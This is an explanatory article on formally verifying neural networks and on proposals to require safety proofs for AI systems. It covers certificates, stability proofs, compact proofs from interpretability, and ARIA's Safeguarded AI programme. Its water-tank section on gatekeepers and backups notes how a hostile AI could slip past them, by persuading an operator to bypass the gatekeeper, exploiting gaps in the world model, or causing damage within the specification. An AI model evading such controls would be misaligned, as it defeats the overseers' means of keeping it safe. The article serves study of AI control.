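Verifiers may also have bugs. ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, but it also got ten results wrong on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had excluded every claim for which they could find a counterexample, so the scoring would be unlikely to expose a false proof.

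### Certificates for a separate checker

A verifier's result is easier to trust if it comes with evidence that a simpler program can check. A counterexample is already such evidence, because anyone can run the network on it. For a proof, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree-shaped certificate. The tree repeats the verifier's splits, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers that expose a contradiction.

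Suppose that someone doubts the bound y ≤ 1 for the first tiny network and thinks that y could be 1.1 or more. In the branch where x ≥ 0, we have y = x, so all of these would have to hold:

- y − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −1.1

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The branch where x ≤ 0 works the same way, with −x in place of x. The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the branches cover every case. As with Lean's kernel, it doesn't matter how the other program found the proof.

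The multipliers of inequalities must not be negative, since a negative one would reverse the inequality. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists this among the conditions its checker tests. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding. It also proves that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 multipliers. The example has two variables and uses three multipliers.

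Certificates can still become very long, because a hard claim may need a huge number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one remedy, which is to prove the claim for a simplified network and then prove that whatever holds for that network also holds for the original.

The checker has to be right too. The verifier Marabou came with a checker written in C++, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says again raised doubts about floating-point precision. Researchers then built the first checker for neural networks that was itself proved correct. Proving a checker correct is much more realistic than proving a whole verifier correct because, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, verifiers are complex programs optimized for speed.

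The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. A "proved" in its results therefore usually means that a large unverified program reported a proof. Certificates would remove the need to trust that program, but they would not by themselves extend a proof about the ideal network to the rounded one. The proof also needs a safety margin larger than the network's rounding error.

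### Controllers with a proof of stability

The ACAS Xu properties are about single recommendations. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so a claim about one step gives little information about where the system ends up.

Engineers have long handled this with a Lyapunov function, a kind of measure of distance from the target. If it falls at every step, the system settles at the target (given some technical conditions). Suppose the target is 0 and a controller moves a device from position x to x − ½ · ReLU(x) + ½ · ReLU(−x), which equals x/2. The tiny network from before, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is a Lyapunov function for this system. If x is positive, V falls from x to x/2, and if x is negative, it falls from −x to −x/2. The device therefore approaches 0 from any starting point.

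Both the controller and V can be trained networks. Nobody has to trust the training, because a verifier checks afterwards that V falls everywhere in the region. If it does, the system can't leave any region of the form V < c, because leaving would require V to rise.

One benchmark in the competition applies this to a drone with four rotors, simplified to two dimensions. The claims cover ring-shaped regions in which V lies between two values. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 claims and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. The network has only 275 parameters. Another small network approximates the physics of the drone's motion, so the theorems are about that approximation and not about a real drone.

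A barrier function is a similar certificate for safety, marking out a set of safe states that the system can never leave. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) stresses that a trained barrier function guarantees nothing until somebody verifies it. The paper combines proofs about the physical system in a proof assistant with a network verifier's results about the controller. According to the paper, proof assistants should eventually be able to check the verifier's certificates as well.

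### Why language models are out of reach

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and current language models have many billions. Bounds tend to get looser with every layer, and looser bounds require more splits. A language model also writes its answer one token at a time and takes each token as part of its next input, so a claim about a whole answer could involve hundreds of runs of the network.

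A verifier needs a formula for the property it checks, even with unlimited computing power. In ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" is a comparison between five outputs, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

A second network could evaluate the first network's output, and one of the competition's benchmarks does something similar with images. One network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof would show only that the two networks agree, which they might do even if the picture showed no vehicle. Similarly, a proof that a language model never writes anything a harm classifier flags would not show that the classifier catches all harmful texts.

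The inputs are hard to define too. The sentence filters in the table are small networks meant to recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers took such questions, generated rewordings of each, turned every version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, but the box can leave out other rewordings of the same question, and most of its points probably correspond to no sentence. So it is unclear how much the 418 proofs or the 662 counterexamples reveal about real conversations.

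### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to get around the problem of size with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. They used the resulting explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, with far less computing than trying every input would take.

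"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, which is few enough to run a model on every one and check its answers.

The networks all learned much the same method. They give each number in the list a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. They then copy the numbers to their output in proportion to these weights. For example, if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, 21 gets about 77% of the weight, so the network outputs 21.

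This explanation allows a shorter proof. Because the output is a weighted average, the hardest lists are those in which the less important numbers are all the same. The proof can therefore cover the list 5, 9, 40, 12 by checking lists such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

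Even shorter proofs use the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They replace the exact weights with an approximation based on size alone and assume the worst case for the resulting error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the weighted average | about 34 million | 95.3% |
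| Also use the pattern in the weights | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The last figure drops to 34.9% without one bookkeeping trick. The trick addresses a weakness that interval bounds also have, which is treating two terms that depend on the same quantity as if both could take their worst values at once.

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the mechanism. They measure this by counting the values a proof has to take from the network without explaining them. The count is about a billion when the proof runs the network on every list, about 16,000 for the second method, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shortest proofs. The shortest proofs hardly differ on this measure, so the evidence comes mostly from the contrast between three groups of proofs on a single toy task. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better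 for networks whose weights followed the simple pattern more closely, a result that seems more useful to people who build methods. A proof can therefore serve as a test of an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose.

The main obstacle is noise. If a calculation contains 100 small errors, each randomly +1 or −1, they mostly cancel and typically total around 10. A proof that doesn't include a reason for the cancellation has to allow for a total of 100. In the transformers, simplifying several matrices separately and assuming the worst about how their errors combine made the guarantee worthless, although the actual error was small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments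 about the typical case.

Later work on larger transformers provides weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces one block of a transformer with a simpler substitute and attaches a certificate of how closely the two agree. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically, but it records agreement only on a particular set of data, not on all inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies certification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its method tries to certify that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but tests showed that some of the certificates were wrong. When the researchers doubled the estimated error instead of multiplying it by 1.5, the wrong certificates disappeared and the share of certified samples fell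 to 40%. Because they relied on tests to find a large enough multiplier, the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof.

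## The proposal to require proofs of safety for AI systems

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely, so some researchers propose controlling what the model can do. A powerful AI system would act only by submitting a plan, program or command together with a proof that carrying it out is safe, and a simple checker would block anything without a valid proof.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

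In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an influential case for requiring proofs of safety. Their paper, *Provably safe systems*, argues that training an AI to follow human preferences is not enough, because people also need protection from hostile AI that may be far more intelligent than they are. But even a far more intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, and cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof is honest.

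The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical machines. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not work without a proof of safety, and computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs.

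An AI would discover a useful algorithm and write it as ordinary code with a proof, so most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted Python code from the network, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Extracting what a language model has learned about chemistry would be far harder.

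The proposal also needs laws, since a manufacturer could otherwise sell chips that run anything. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before selling a product.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things:

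- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model

An untrusted AI can write both the plan and the certificate, because a bad certificate will fail the check, just as Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof. People can't delegate the world model and the specification so easily, because no kernel can check whether a world model leaves out something important.

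The strongest certificate Dalrymple and colleagues consider is a proof that the system always meets the specification. They also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation or, where that isn't feasible, an estimate of the limit that would converge with enough computing. Such an estimate could still be too low at any given time, so "guaranteed" covers assurances of very different strengths.

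Supporters of the proposal want proofs of safety because conditions can change after testing. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a failure, but its failure rate could rise if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars.

### A water tank with an untrusted controller

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the level must stay between 100 and 900 centimetres. Once a minute, the AI reads the level from a sensor and decides how much water the pump will add over the next minute, from 0 to 60 centimetres. The town uses between 20 and 40 centimetres a minute, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres either way.

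The AI can be a network that nobody understands. A small program, the gatekeeper, adds the amount the AI requests to the sensor reading, and approves the request only if the total is between 150 and 910. This Lean theorem shows that the rule is strict enough:

```
theorem tank (level reading pump demand : ℝ)
    (s1 : reading ≤ level + 10) (s2 : level ≤ reading + 10)
    (d1 : 20 ≤ demand) (d2 : demand ≤ 40)
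    (g1 : 150 ≤ reading + pump) (g2 : reading + pump ≤ 910) :
    100 ≤ level + pump - demand ∧ level + pump - demand ≤ 900 := by
  constructor <;> linarith
```

The hypotheses `s1` and `s2` are about the sensor, `d1` and `d2` are about demand, and `g1` and `g2` are the gatekeeper's rule. The conclusion is that the level will be within its limits a minute later. The tactic `linarith` proves both limits hold by adding up inequalities. In the worst case for the lower limit, the true level is 10 below the reading and the town uses 40, which leaves 150 − 10 − 40 = 100. In the worst case for the upper limit, the result is 910 + 10 − 20 = 900.

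If the gatekeeper refuses a request, a simple backup controller takes over. It runs the pump at full power when the reading is below 500 and turns it off otherwise. For example, if the reading is 880 and the AI requests 50, the total is 930, so the gatekeeper refuses the request. The backup then turns the pump off because 880 is above 500.

The backup's choices always satisfy the rule. While the level is within its limits, the reading is between 90 and 910. Full power then gives a total of at least 150, and an idle pump gives at most 910. So if the level starts within its limits, it stays there whatever the AI requests. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup.

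The guarantee depends on all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The level starts between 100 and 900 | Someone switches the system on when the tank is almost empty |
| The sensor is accurate to within 10 cm | Ice jams the float |
| The town uses 20 to 40 cm a minute | A water main bursts |
| The pump delivers the amount ordered | The power fails |
| The gatekeeper and backup run correctly every minute | The compiler has a bug, or the processor crashes |
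| The AI can affect the tank only through its requests | The AI persuades an operator to bypass the gatekeeper |
| A level between 100 and 900 is all the town needs | The water is contaminated |

Only the assumptions about the sensor and the demand appear as hypotheses in the Lean theorem, and people have to think of the other assumptions themselves. The AI can also do damage without breaking the specification, for instance by switching the pump on and off every minute until it wears out.

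If strict limits are unrealistic, the certificate can give a probability instead. Suppose operating records show that the chance of a sensor, demand or pump problem in any given minute is at most one in a billion. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of a problem during the year is at most about 0.05%. Backup equipment helps only if its failures are independent. Two sensors that each fail on one cold night in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million if their failures were independent, but the same frost could easily jam both.

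### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof about the tank needs only arithmetic, but a proof about the DNA synthesizer in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario would have to show that a molecule is harmless to people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

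Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model. The model can be deliberately conservative, allowing for more outcomes than could really happen. The tank's model, for example, needs only limits on how much water people use, not predictions of when they will take baths.

This is a good answer where somebody knows the safe limits. Nobody knows them for a new protein, so a cautious model would have to reject almost everything new. Someone could still prove that a synthesizer rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen, because it would not be on the list.

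Another answer is to have AI learn the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that other programs can analyse formally, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of a simplified model. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation or memory can affect the system's decisions. A measured error also applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented conditions. Social systems are especially difficult to model because people, like the drivers around the self-driving car, change their behaviour in response to the AI.

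### Why harm is hard to specify

Dalrymple and colleagues would like a specification under which an AI never takes an action that may plausibly harm a person. They admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, and suggest defining harm separately for each application or requiring the system to meet several specifications at once. Several specifications offer more protection if at least one covers the danger, but a tank of contaminated water, for example, will satisfy them all if none covers water quality.

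Ammann's plan includes specifications that compare the risk of a bad outcome with the risk if the system had done nothing. This avoids blaming an AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but the comparison can be too generous. Doing nothing would empty the water tank, so even a poor controller would look like an improvement. People still have to list the bad outcomes.

Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of specifications, with AI helping them find omissions. They recommend starting with easier goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This goal is far more precise than "do no harm", and achieving it would prevent many attacks. It would not stop an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, because the attacker would then have valid credentials.

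### Faulty readings and hostile systems

Dickson also doubts that sensors can supply accurate enough data about the initial state of a real environment. The theorem can include the sensor error, as with the tank's 10 centimetres. The system can also check continuously whether the readings fit the model, which is called run-time monitoring in Ammann's plan. In the tank, the true level can change by at most 40 centimetres a minute, so the reading can change by at most 60, and a sudden jump of 200 would show that the readings no longer fit the model.

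Such a monitor can miss a slow fault. Suppose the pump adds 30 centimetres a minute and the town uses 20, so the level rises by 10. If the sensor also drifts downwards by 20 centimetres a minute, its reading falls by 10, just as an accurate sensor's would if the town were using 40. Every reading fits the model, but a tank that starts at 500 centimetres reaches its upper limit in about 40 minutes. An independent second sensor would probably reveal the problem, but it would add another assumption.

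The most general objection is that a proof applies to a model, and the real world may differ from that model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. More ordinary omissions from the model are a greater worry. For example, if the model leaves out timing, a program proved correct can still leak a secret through its running time.

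Supporters can reply that all engineering relies on imperfect models, and that these can still prevent most failures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

But a hostile AI, unlike wind, might search for mistakes in an engineer's calculations. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that secure hardware could make it "provably physically impossible" to violate a specification. This is too strong, because the proof rules out violations only in the model. They warn that a hostile AI will find and exploit any weakness, and that includes weaknesses in the model. They are more convincing when they compare proofs with the alternatives. A certificate with stated assumptions at least gives defenders a list of things to protect, while a series of successful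 tests doesn't.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was one of the best arguments against the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* suggested that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system was probably impossible. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does, but they expected AI to do both.

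The proposal was largely right about ordinary programs, as the proofs about lean-zip and MongoDB's protocol show. The objection that proofs take too much work is now much weaker for software, although it still applies to proofs about large neural networks.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that provably safe systems could not compete with generally capable AI. Making proofs easier to produce weakens this argument when a developer only has to add a proof to a program, but does little to weaken it when the developer has to replace a capable network with simpler code that is easier to verify.

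Provers do little to answer the objections about models, specifications and measurements, because those objections are about whether the theorem is the right one. Provers can expose some inconsistencies. If someone set the gatekeeper's upper limit to 920 instead of 910, a solver would quickly find a case in which the tank goes over its limit. But it could not reveal that a burst water main might drain the tank by 80 centimetres a minute. Progress in AI also helps attackers search for such gaps.

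### Narrower claims about software

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Verifying software is a narrower aim that avoids much of the modelling problem, because people designed the computers and programming languages that the proofs are about. But official processor specifications are often hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two manufacturers may interpret differently.

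*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British agency ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), argues that defenders could gain a lasting advantage over attacks that work by sending data to a program. These attacks need the program to do something its designers didn't intend, and a proof can rule that out. The claim doesn't cover attacks that trick employees or that exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or information leaked physically, such as through power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by the claim account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

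The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the programme produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and that expert attackers could not break the software.

Verified software could also confine an AI agent. A theorem might show, for example, that the agent can send data only through one approved channel. This would be valuable even though it would not show that everything the agent sends is harmless.

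### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's call for proposals is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 with a much broader aim. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author of the 2024 framework. Under the original plan, researchers would develop languages and tools for world models, specifications and certificates, and a non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. Other teams would then use the resulting "gatekeeper" AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams began work on applications.

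In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no team would have won.

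ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the pace of AI had disproved an assumption behind that work, namely that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

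These reasons are about speed and politics. ARIA did not conclude that the physical applications were impossible, and the plan still includes them as a later goal. But because of the change, the programme no longer directly tests the original proposal.

The programme has so far produced mostly foundational work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to contribute to a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. Galois is developing Metron, a benchmark for how well AI can reason formally about code. As of early December 2026, the programme's main page describes no AI system that controls physical equipment under a safety certificate.

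The cybersecurity work has just begun. ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams and a group of independent attackers, and has since announced eight research projects with £22 million in funding. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The call sets out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and a real system may violate the assumptions behind its proof. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
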